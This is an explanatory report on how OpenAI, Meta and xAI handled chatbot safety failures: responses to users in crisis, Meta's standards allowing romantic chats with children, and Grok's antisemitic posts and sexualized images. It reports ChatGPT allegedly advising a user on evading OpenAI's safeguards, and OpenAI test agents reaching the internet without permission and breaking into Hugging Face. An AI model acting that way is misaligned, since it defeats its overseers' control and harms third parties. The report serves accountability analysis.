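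A more direct fix came in May 2026, 13 months after Adam's death. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, but only when there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The company also trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within one conversation. In its own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% where the user might harm someone else. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

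### The model policy team

Model Policy, a team within OpenAI's Safety Systems group, was largely responsible for ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Model Policy Manager*, the team writes detailed categories of risk for use in training and sets the criteria for judging a model's answers. The advertisement lists mental health and teen safety among the team's main subjects. Andrea Vallone founded the team and spent her last year at OpenAI leading research on how models should respond to emotional dependency and signs of mental-health problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

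Model Policy was separate from Model Behavior, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries credit with helping turn a cautious, robotic chatbot into a warm and empathetic one. The Raines' complaint covers both teams' work, since it alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous information and presented itself as the only confidant who understood their son. Sympathetic replies can meet every standard for tone and still help isolate someone after three months of daily use. Either team could easily have regarded that as the other's problem.

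OpenAI staff had known about this kind of risk for years. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025, according to Gizmodo. But Orlins writes that a month earlier the company had removed self-harm from a published list of content that ChatGPT was not allowed to engage with. If that is right, somebody at OpenAI decided to rely more on the model's judgment in these conversations. It isn't publicly known who made that decision or whether Model Policy agreed with it.

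Vallone, who founded Model Policy, left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Jan Leike. Since Model Policy belongs to Safety Systems, it presumably reported in the interim to that group's head, Johannes Heidecke, who had been the executive above Vallone. Heidecke left in July 2026 and Saachi Jain became interim head, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

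### The October 2025 update

The biggest documented repair dates from Vallone's last months at the company. More than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in OpenAI's network helped with the GPT-5 update that it deployed on October 3. They wrote ideal answers, advised on the company's approach and rated replies, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table shows OpenAI's estimates of how many people have such conversations and how much the update helped.

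| Kind of conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in bad replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 (OpenAI's estimate) | Fall in bad replies on hard cases, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% |

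ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people. If one reviewer could read the conversations of 100 people a day, OpenAI would need 2,400 reviewers working five days a week to review each person's conversations once each week. Human reviewers can therefore reach only a small share of the people in distress, and most will get whatever answer the model has learned to give.

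OpenAI did most of the measuring itself. The "65-80%" in its announcement is the company's estimate, based on its own definition of a bad reply. Clinicians found smaller improvements, even though they compared the update with an older model. But they judged deliberately difficult conversations, where improvement may be harder, so their figures and OpenAI's don't contradict each other. OpenAI called these clinicians independent, but they came from the network that had also written sample answers and advised on the approach. They agreed on 71% to 77% of replies, so experts often disagree about what a good answer looks like.

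Hill and Valentino-DeVries report some outside support for the improvement. The MIT lab that had earlier studied ChatGPT users with OpenAI found the new model significantly better in simulated mental-health crises, but it was less good with people who felt addicted to chatbots.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases, alongside suicide and self-harm. This made testing for Model Policy's concerns a regular part of the release process, but OpenAI did not say what score would count as a failure or who would act on it.

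### The Tumbler Ridge account

In another case, people at OpenAI did read the flagged conversations. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in British Columbia, after flagging it over conversations about gun violence. The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (CityNews, 2026) that the company did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

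The parties dispute what happened inside the company. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia, which sued in September, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Its allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on a *Guardian* report. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, which in August 2025 was an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Both accounts could be true, since a reviewer might see a credible threat where a manager sees no imminent one.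 If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers could close an account on their own authority but could not decide to call the police.

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 suits over the shooting. Thirty of the plaintiffs are witnesses, whose lawyers announced their suits in September. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that product-liability law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. It has also asked for the case to be heard in British Columbia instead, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley set a hearing on that request for December 17.

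There is less evidence about what OpenAI changed afterwards. Altman apologized publicly, but the province alleges in its suit that the company failed to deliver the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The clearest documented change is the May 2026 update, which covers people who may harm others. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT gave 52% more safe responses in such cases when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI did not mention the shooting when it announced the update.

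### Who reviews ChatGPT's replies after a ban

The ban evidently did not end Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT. Infobae calls the account OpenAI closed in June her first, and OpenAI said in a court filing that her use was about 30 messages a day until October 2025 and about three a day from November. Anyone who opens a new account after a ban gets the same model.

ChatGPT's replies may have been part of the problem. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT encouraged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's work on a gun accessory and advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's safeguards, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If so, the model was helping her evade the team whose job was to catch her. Reviewers who read such a conversation would find fault with both the user's conduct and the model's, but the process OpenAI described in August 2025 only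 gives them a way to act against the user, by banning the account or referring the case to the police.

OpenAI uses data from real conversations to find risks before it retrains ChatGPT, as it did for the October update. But it has not said whether conversations from banned accounts go to Model Policy, or whether anyone checks ChatGPT's replies in them. Such a check should be manageable, because bans over planned violence are presumably far rarer than signs of suicidal intent, which 1.2 million people show each week. Staff could mark each reply that broke OpenAI's rules for its models and turn the worst into tests for the next release. One obstacle may be legal, since future plaintiffs could use a written record that ChatGPT answered badly.

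In court, OpenAI points out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That may help its argument that it had no reason to call the police, but it does not address how ChatGPT replied. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is asking about the replies, including whether they could have influenced behavior. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents. Niki Sharma, the attorney general at the time, said the company also refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full history sealed, arguing that publishing it could affect a police investigation.

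*British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province wants the case to stay in California because the most important evidence is in the United States. That evidence includes OpenAI's internal review records, which could show whether anyone who handled the account in June 2025 reported ChatGPT's replies to the people who could have changed them.

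## Meta's chatbot rules on conversations with children

In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, whose main job was to prevent harm from the company's AI products. Less than two years later, Reuters reported that Meta's written standards allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Even perfect enforcement of those standards would have let these conversations through. By contrast, ChatGPT's worst replies to people in crisis broke OpenAI's rules, so better enforcement might have caught them.

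Most of the Responsible AI team moved to Meta's generative AI group and others went to its AI infrastructure unit, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), which credits The Information. Computing reported that Meta wanted to "enhance collaboration and proximity to core product development". Spokesman Jon Carvill said the former members would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Microsoft had given much the same reason for moving its ethics staff into product teams.

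The team had already lost members to layoffs earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. In September 2022, Meta had also closed its Responsible Innovation team, which considered the possible downsides of the company's products. A Meta vice president had praised that team only a year before (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). When Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024, many of its remaining responsible-AI specialists therefore worked in its generative AI group. They could have objected to the rules for these chatbots before any training began if managers had asked them to read the rules, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

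### What the standards allowed

The document that Reuters obtained, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. It defined which chatbot behavior Meta's staff and contractors should accept when building and training these products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

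The standards permitted "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child and compliments on a child's attractiveness. One permitted example was a reply to an eight-year-old. The standards did prohibit language that presented a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Whoever wrote this part had evidently thought about children and decided where the limit should be.

After Reuters sent questions in early August 2025, Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the updated document.

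Stone's explanation implies that Meta had a policy prohibiting sexual roleplay between adults and minors and a conflicting set of standards that permitted romance with a child. He may have meant that the policy took priority, but a contractor judging hundreds of replies would probably follow the standards, which included worked examples.

The wording of the standards may partly reflect Meta's long experience of moderating users' posts. Moderation rules set out what a platform will tolerate, which can reasonably include much that the company would never say itself. Meta likewise warned in the document that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it, and that she was puzzled Meta would let its chatbots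 generate some of what the standards allowed.

### How a written standard becomes a model's conduct

Reuters did not describe every step Meta took to apply the document, but developers generally use such standards in similar ways. Labelers read sample conversations, mark replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and choose the better of two replies. Engineers then train the model on the approved replies or use the labels to build a reward model.

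Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot to be their partner. One possible reply kindly declines and changes the subject, and another plays along. In this invented example, the first reply earns a reward of 0.5 for pleasing the user and the second earns 0.8. If the standards prohibit romance with minors, labelers mark the second reply as unacceptable, and a penalty of 1 lowers its score to −0.2, so the model learns to decline. If the standards permit it, the second reply keeps its higher score and the model learns to play along. Permissive standards can therefore teach a model to flirt with children without any instruction to do so, when the rest of the training rewards whatever users like.

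Later checks then tend to repeat the mistake. Supervisors usually compare labelers' work with the written standards, so they would mark a contractor wrong for rejecting the romantic reply. A classifier trained on the same labels would let the reply through, and a tester who judged the model by the standards would not count it as a failure. Even if a parent complained, a reviewer who looked up the rule would find that the chatbot had followed it. Only someone with the standing to question the rule itself could have corrected it.

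Outsiders had that standing, in a sense, but could not read the rule. Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best evidence of how these systems can be expected to behave, and he wanted AI laboratories to be more open about such decisions. Meta withdrew the passages within weeks of a news agency's questions, which supports his view. But publishing only a summary might not have been enough, because Meta could have promised age-appropriate conversation in a one-page set of principles and left out the example with the eight-year-old.

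### What the child-safety staff had said

Some people inside Meta had objected to romantic chatbots involving minors more than a year before the Reuters report. Their messages became public on January 26, 2026, in a filing by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who had sued Meta over harm to children on its platforms. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the messages.

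In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become the main thing teenagers used the companions for. In March, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had pushed hard for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision", meaning a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In the same exchange, they mentioned that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use.

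The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, only other people's accounts of his views. According to a summary of a February 20, 2024 meeting, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted to let adults have racier conversations. But according to another message, he believed Meta should block explicit conversations with at least its younger teenagers and prevent adults from having romantic chats with bots posing as minors. Stone cited those views in Meta's defense and accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". Torrez selected the filing's messages to help win his case.

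Sinha and Davis were objecting to companions designed to seem childlike for adults who wanted them, while the passages in the content standards allowed romantic talk with actual children. The messages quoted by Reuters don't show whether Sinha, Davis or Clegg had read those passages. They do show that staff responsible for noticing this kind of harm had noticed a very similar one, but could only push for changes.

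The employee's account also makes Meta's stated reason for dispersing its Responsible AI team look weaker. Most of the team had moved to the generative AI group. A few months later, according to the employee, that group's leaders rejected a safeguard that other staff wanted.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on August 15, 2025, the day after Reuters published its report. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he told Zuckerberg that his subcommittee would find out who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect. He gave Meta until September 19 to produce every draft of the standards, its safety reviews, and records showing who had decided to change the standards. Senator Edward Markey also wrote to Meta and criticized it for not changing the rules until Reuters exposed them.

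On September 11, 2025, the FTC sent orders to seven companies, including Meta, Instagram, OpenAI and Character Technologies (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The agency asked what they had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, limit children's use of them, and tell parents about the risks (FTC, 2025). It was using its power to demand information for a study, so the orders did not accuse Meta of breaking the law. The FTC does not seem to have published any findings. Its wider 2026 investigation of AI companies, described in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, is separate.

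New Mexico's lawsuit has gone furthest. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay $727m in New Mexico* (the headline uses Singapore dollars). The case was mostly about social media, so these sums are a poor measure of the harm the chatbots did.

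In the one order directly about the chatbots, the judge required Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with them, and to stop adults there from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a child. The decree lasts five years, and Meta must report on its compliance twice a year, according to WAM's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026). Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* reported that the judge found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance and exempted it from the required changes. The order may therefore not cover Meta's chatbots on WhatsApp.

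Meta said it would appeal. Later in August, it was also on trial in federal court in California, where 29 states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, and Meta denied that its platforms harm them, according to ABC News' *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026) and The Straits Times.

### What changed for teenagers

Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, about a year and a half after employees discussed Zuckerberg's rejection of such controls. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promised that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics their children discussed. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), they also wrote that Meta was basing its chatbots' answers to teenagers on movie ratings for ages 13 and up, and that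 teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, none of them romantic.

On January 23, 2026, Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause also covered self-declared adults whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. Meta announced the pause quietly, in an update to the October post, shortly before the New Mexico trial, as Oreskovic (2026) noted in *Fortune*. The timing suggests the lawsuit played a part, though Meta gave the new version as its reason.

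Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, tested Meta AI and found that its safeguards failed when teenagers were most vulnerable, including in conversations about suicide and eating disorders. In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it let parents see the topics of their children's chats in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

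Most of these measures change who can use the chatbots or what parents can see. The movie-rating guideline changes what the chatbots should say, but Mosseri and Wang did not explain who approves the detailed standards behind it, or whether the child-safety staff can now reject any passage in them.

### A bad decision, or nobody's decision

The approvals may suggest that the standards had clear owners who made a bad decision. Together, the legal, public policy and engineering staff could have noticed the problem, refused the document and changed what the model learned. An ethicist was also involved in the approval, whereas Microsoft's ethics team had no comparable role in the launch of Bing Image Creator. The limits in the standards also roughly match what employees said Zuckerberg wanted: to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers but otherwise be less restrictive. The staff who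 wrote the standards may have faithfully turned his general direction into examples. In that case, a new owner or another review team would have made little difference unless it could overrule him.

But several people can sign off on a document without anyone taking responsibility for the whole. A lawyer may check whether a passage could get the company sued, a policy specialist may consider how politicians will react, and an engineer may check whether labelers can apply it. Each may assume that someone else has asked whether a chatbot should talk this way to a child, especially if an ethicist has also signed off.

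The document's length makes this worse. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of spotting a bad passage if they read it. If all three read all 200 pages, they all miss the passage 6.4% of the time. If they divide the pages, only one of them reads the passage and it gets through 40% of the time, though the document still has three approvals.

Meta called the passages erroneous, which fits this second account better. But the company had good reason to prefer that account, since an error is less embarrassing than a decision by people it would have to name. The example with the eight-year-old is also hard to explain as an oversight by anyone who read it.

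I think the evidence points to identifiable people who made the broader decisions to open companion chatbots to minors and to do without parental controls. Employees said the generative AI group's leaders and Zuckerberg refused parental controls. It is much less clear that anyone at that level chose the passages about children, which may well have survived because approval was shared.

The drafts that Hawley demanded could settle much of this. If an approver questioned the passages and someone overruled the objection, the standards had an owner who made a bad decision. If no approver commented on those pages and each signed off on only one part, shared approval is the better explanation. In April 2026, New Mexico also asked for a court-appointed monitor who could examine Meta's internal systems and take confidential reports from employees, according to Fortune (2026). Such a monitor could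 ask the approvers what they thought their signatures covered.

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, yet the passages on conversations with children were still in Meta's chatbot standards when Reuters asked about them in August. Meta later removed them. Its records should show whether anyone checked the standards after the April article and who had the authority to delete the passages.

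## Grok, from a company with few separate safety teams

At Meta, three departments approved the chatbot standards, and it is still unclear who was responsible for the passages about children. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had barely enough safety staff to divide between departments. Grok still had three serious public failures between May 2025 and January 2026, which suggests that dividing the work is not the only reason failures are left without an owner.

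People can use Grok in its own app. They can also tag the @grok account in a post on X, the social network Musk bought in 2022, and Grok replies in public. X now belongs to xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

### Two or three people on the safety team

xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that draws on former employees and internal documents. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. *MechaHitler*, a documentary by 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work on AI risk, also puts the number of dedicated safety researchers at two.

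A few senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior, and three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* identifies them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety, Norman Mu, who led post-training and reasoning safety, and Alex Chen, who led personality and model behavior. If that is right, xAI had much the same functions as its rivals, but each depended on very few people.

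Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, led both research and safety until he left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). His role nominally made him close to an owner, since he had a duty to look out for problems and presumably authority over the people who could fix them.

Devin Kim, an engineer who reported to Ba, describes him very differently. Kim joined xAI's post-training team in 2024 and later led its research tooling. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he alleges that Ba rejected the safeguards he proposed and once told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" (Bellan, 2026, *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*). Ba allegedly said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Kim says that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, in the week Kim was due to present his safety findings to the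 company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment (Claims Journal, 2026, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*). Kim, now president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, repeated his criticism before the New York City Council in October (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*).

According to the suit, which does not blame Musk, he told xAI to test its models properly and had to intervene when Ba tried to avoid tests required in the EU. But a former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. Both accounts could be right if Musk wanted tests for weapons risks but disliked limits on Grok's answers about politics or sex.

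In 2026 it became harder to tell where the safety staff fit within xAI. The day after Ba announced his departure, Musk reorganized the company into four areas: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and a software company run by AI agents. He told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None of the four was a safety group, though each could have had safety staff. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," a former employee said in The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*.

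Yet after the scandal over sexualized images in January, xAI also advertised for new safety staff, including someone to build software that detects abuse, spam and threats to children, as Siddiqui and colleagues reported. That is mostly policy-enforcement work. In June, xAI put an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet business in charge of the human data team, whose hundreds of workers help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

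### May 2025: an edit that avoided review

Early on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including some about baseball.

xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and restored the earlier prompt, as The Decoder reported. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that someone had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. When Grok later questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, xAI blamed the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*.

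Reviewers of prompt changes could have stopped the edit if they had seen it. xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they got around the review. 80,000 Hours notes that Musk had been calling for more attention to the same subject, but that does not show who made the edit.

In February, a change to Grok had also reached the public without an effective check. An employee added an instruction that kept Grok from using sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee and that xAI removed the instruction after users noticed it.

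At xAI, one person could change the model too easily, whereas in most of the failures at other companies, the people who saw a problem lacked the means to change it. A small company may be more prone to xAI's mistake because fewer people have to take part in a change, but a larger one can make it too by letting individual engineers edit the live prompt.

### July 2025: sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

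On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X, called itself "MechaHitler", and gave suggestions for breaking into a user's home and assaulting him. In a letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that an "unintended update" to the code around the @grok account had reactivated old instructions on July 7. The instructions were to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people and to match the tone of the user's post, so an extremist post could draw an extremist reply.

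Lim called this "a bug, plain and simple" and said that xAI had not changed the underlying model. Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. House members had asked why such posts should not be taken as evidence of what Grok had learned in training. Instructions to be blunt and match a user's tone lead to praise for Hitler only if the model's training has not prevented it. According to 80,000 Hours, Musk spent several hours trying to fix the problem with a better system prompt, then gave up on that approach.

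In a separate and deliberate change at about the same time, xAI told Grok on July 6 to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. xAI blamed the old instructions rather than this new one. Outsiders cannot easily separate the effects of the two sets of instructions, especially since 80,000 Hours found signs that xAI had also quietly introduced a new model that weekend.

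According to 80,000 Hours' timeline, the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. in California on July 7, and users in Poland noticed the change in Grok's replies on Tuesday morning, local time. xAI turned off the account's text replies at 3:13 p.m. California time on July 8, just over 16 hours after the update. Whoever approved the code could have caught the old instructions before the update went live, and a team watching Grok's replies could have ended the episode much sooner.

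xAI deleted the instructions, apologized, and promised more tests before releases. But it launched its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, before it had publicly explained the posts. Someone could have held that release until xAI understood what had gone wrong, and nobody did.

### The sexualized images of December and January

The image scandal was different because xAI staff had deliberately helped make Grok more sexual. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI originally told workers on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 the rule had changed, and one worker on the image generator said it was now acceptable to label AI-generated nudes. The worker had often seen requests to "undress" someone since that spring, and estimated Grok complied about 90% of the time.

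Musk was pressing xAI to make Grok more popular and promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to it. In December, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person and the result could spread at once. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, or about three a second. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

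X's usual defenses were poorly suited to this because platforms find much child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a newly generated picture has no match there. X also had fewer people to write new defenses. According to The Verge, Australia's online-safety regulator said that X had laid off 30% of its trust-and-safety staff and cut its safety engineers by 80% since Musk's takeover.

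Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Musk could have delayed or restricted the tools, and presumably the product managers who released them could have too. xAI's three safety leaders were leaving that month, and it is not known whether any of them objected.

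xAI did not give one clear cause. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok refused to make anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected. That could explain some of the worst pictures. It is a poor explanation for millions of them in 11 days, or for a worker's estimate that Grok had been complying with such requests for months.

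X's first fix was to limit image generation to paying users. In a statement quoted in PBS's *When AI harassment goes mainstream*, it then said it had stopped the @grok account worldwide from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X and xAI promised to block newly created pictures of this kind only in places where they are illegal.

California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. Blasting News' *xAI* (2026) reports that California also sent a cease-and-desist order and that India issued a formal order. In mid-February, *xAI* still described penalties as a risk to the company. The Commission was examining whether X had broken EU law when it deployed Grok, so its investigation covered the decision to release the tools as well as the pictures users made with them.

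### How xAI's promised controls held up

xAI announced new controls after each incident, and later events tested several of them.

| Control | Announced | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub | May 2025 | July's old instructions reached Grok through other code |
| Extra checks on prompt changes | May 2025 | It is not known whether they covered the July code change |
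| A monitoring team working around the clock | May 2025 | The July posts continued for hours; 80,000 Hours |
| More tests before releases | After the July posts | It is not known whether they covered December's image tools |
| Blocks on revealing images of real people | January 2026 | US users could still create them in the Grok app; Siddiqui and colleagues |

Publishing the prompts did some good, because outsiders could read the instruction about politically incorrect claims, and it was in the news before the worst posts appeared. But outsiders could only criticize the instruction. Lawmakers soon wanted to know what happened before an update went out. In a July 2025 letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), they asked xAI whether it had followed a different process for the May change.

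xAI was slower to publish evidence about its models. According to Blasting News, it missed a May 2025 date for a promised safety framework, which outside observers considered vague and incomplete. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's risks and tests, and took more than a month to publish one. The tests in it, some by outside evaluators including the UK government, found that Grok 4 without safeguards might help someone make a biological weapon, according to 80,000 Hours.

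Most of the controls from 2025 guard against mistakes and unauthorized changes by employees. They would have done little about the image tools, because the company had decided to release them. A reviewer who can confirm that a change was approved may still have no power to refuse a product the chief executive wants.

### What one company can show

xAI's record is evidence against the idea that a company can avoid these failures simply by having fewer safety teams. The May and July incidents are the better evidence, since there is no sign that a dispute or a gap between teams caused either of them. The image scandal is more ambiguous. X's safety staff could see what users were doing but did not know whom to tell at xAI, which is just the kind of gap that divided responsibility would produce. xAI had few safety teams of its own, but its product crossed a boundary between two organizations.

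The comparison cannot show how much the small safety staff contributed to Grok's failures. Musk also had strong views about what Grok should say, wanted people to spend more time with it, and pushed the company to move very fast. A rival with the same staffing but a more cautious leader might have had none of these incidents, and xAI might have had all of them even with a safety team of 50. Grok's failures are also unusually visible because it replies on a public social network. ChatGPT flattered people mostly in private, so counting known incidents would make xAI look worse than it was.

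Comparing Grok's behavior before and after 2026 wouldn't isolate the effect of safety hiring either. xAI advertised for safety staff in the same months that SpaceX took over the company, Ba and other senior people left, and Musk reorganized it. If Grok behaves better afterward, any of these changes could be the reason.

Short lines of authority may have helped xAI respond quickly. It silenced the @grok account within a day of the July update, whereas OpenAI took several days to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o. But praise for Hitler is much easier to recognize than flattery, and by the time a company has to act that quickly, the failure is already public. If Kim's account is accurate, concentrated authority had a serious drawback, because Ba was in charge of safety and was rejecting the safeguards, so Kim had to hope that Musk would overrule him.

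## OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety and research, and agents that acted without permission

In the week of July 6, 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. xAI had a similar arrangement when Jimmy Ba led both research and safety. In the same week, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running code and using other software.) Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

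To measure the full hacking ability of its models, OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. A launch gate would not have helped, because there was no launch to delay. Someone had to notice what the agents were doing, stop the test, and repair the model or the environment it ran in.

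### The merger and the incident

OpenAI had been reassigning executives since April, when Fidji Simo, its head of AGI deployment, went on medical leave and others took on her responsibilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, took over product work and kept it when Simo gave up her job in July.

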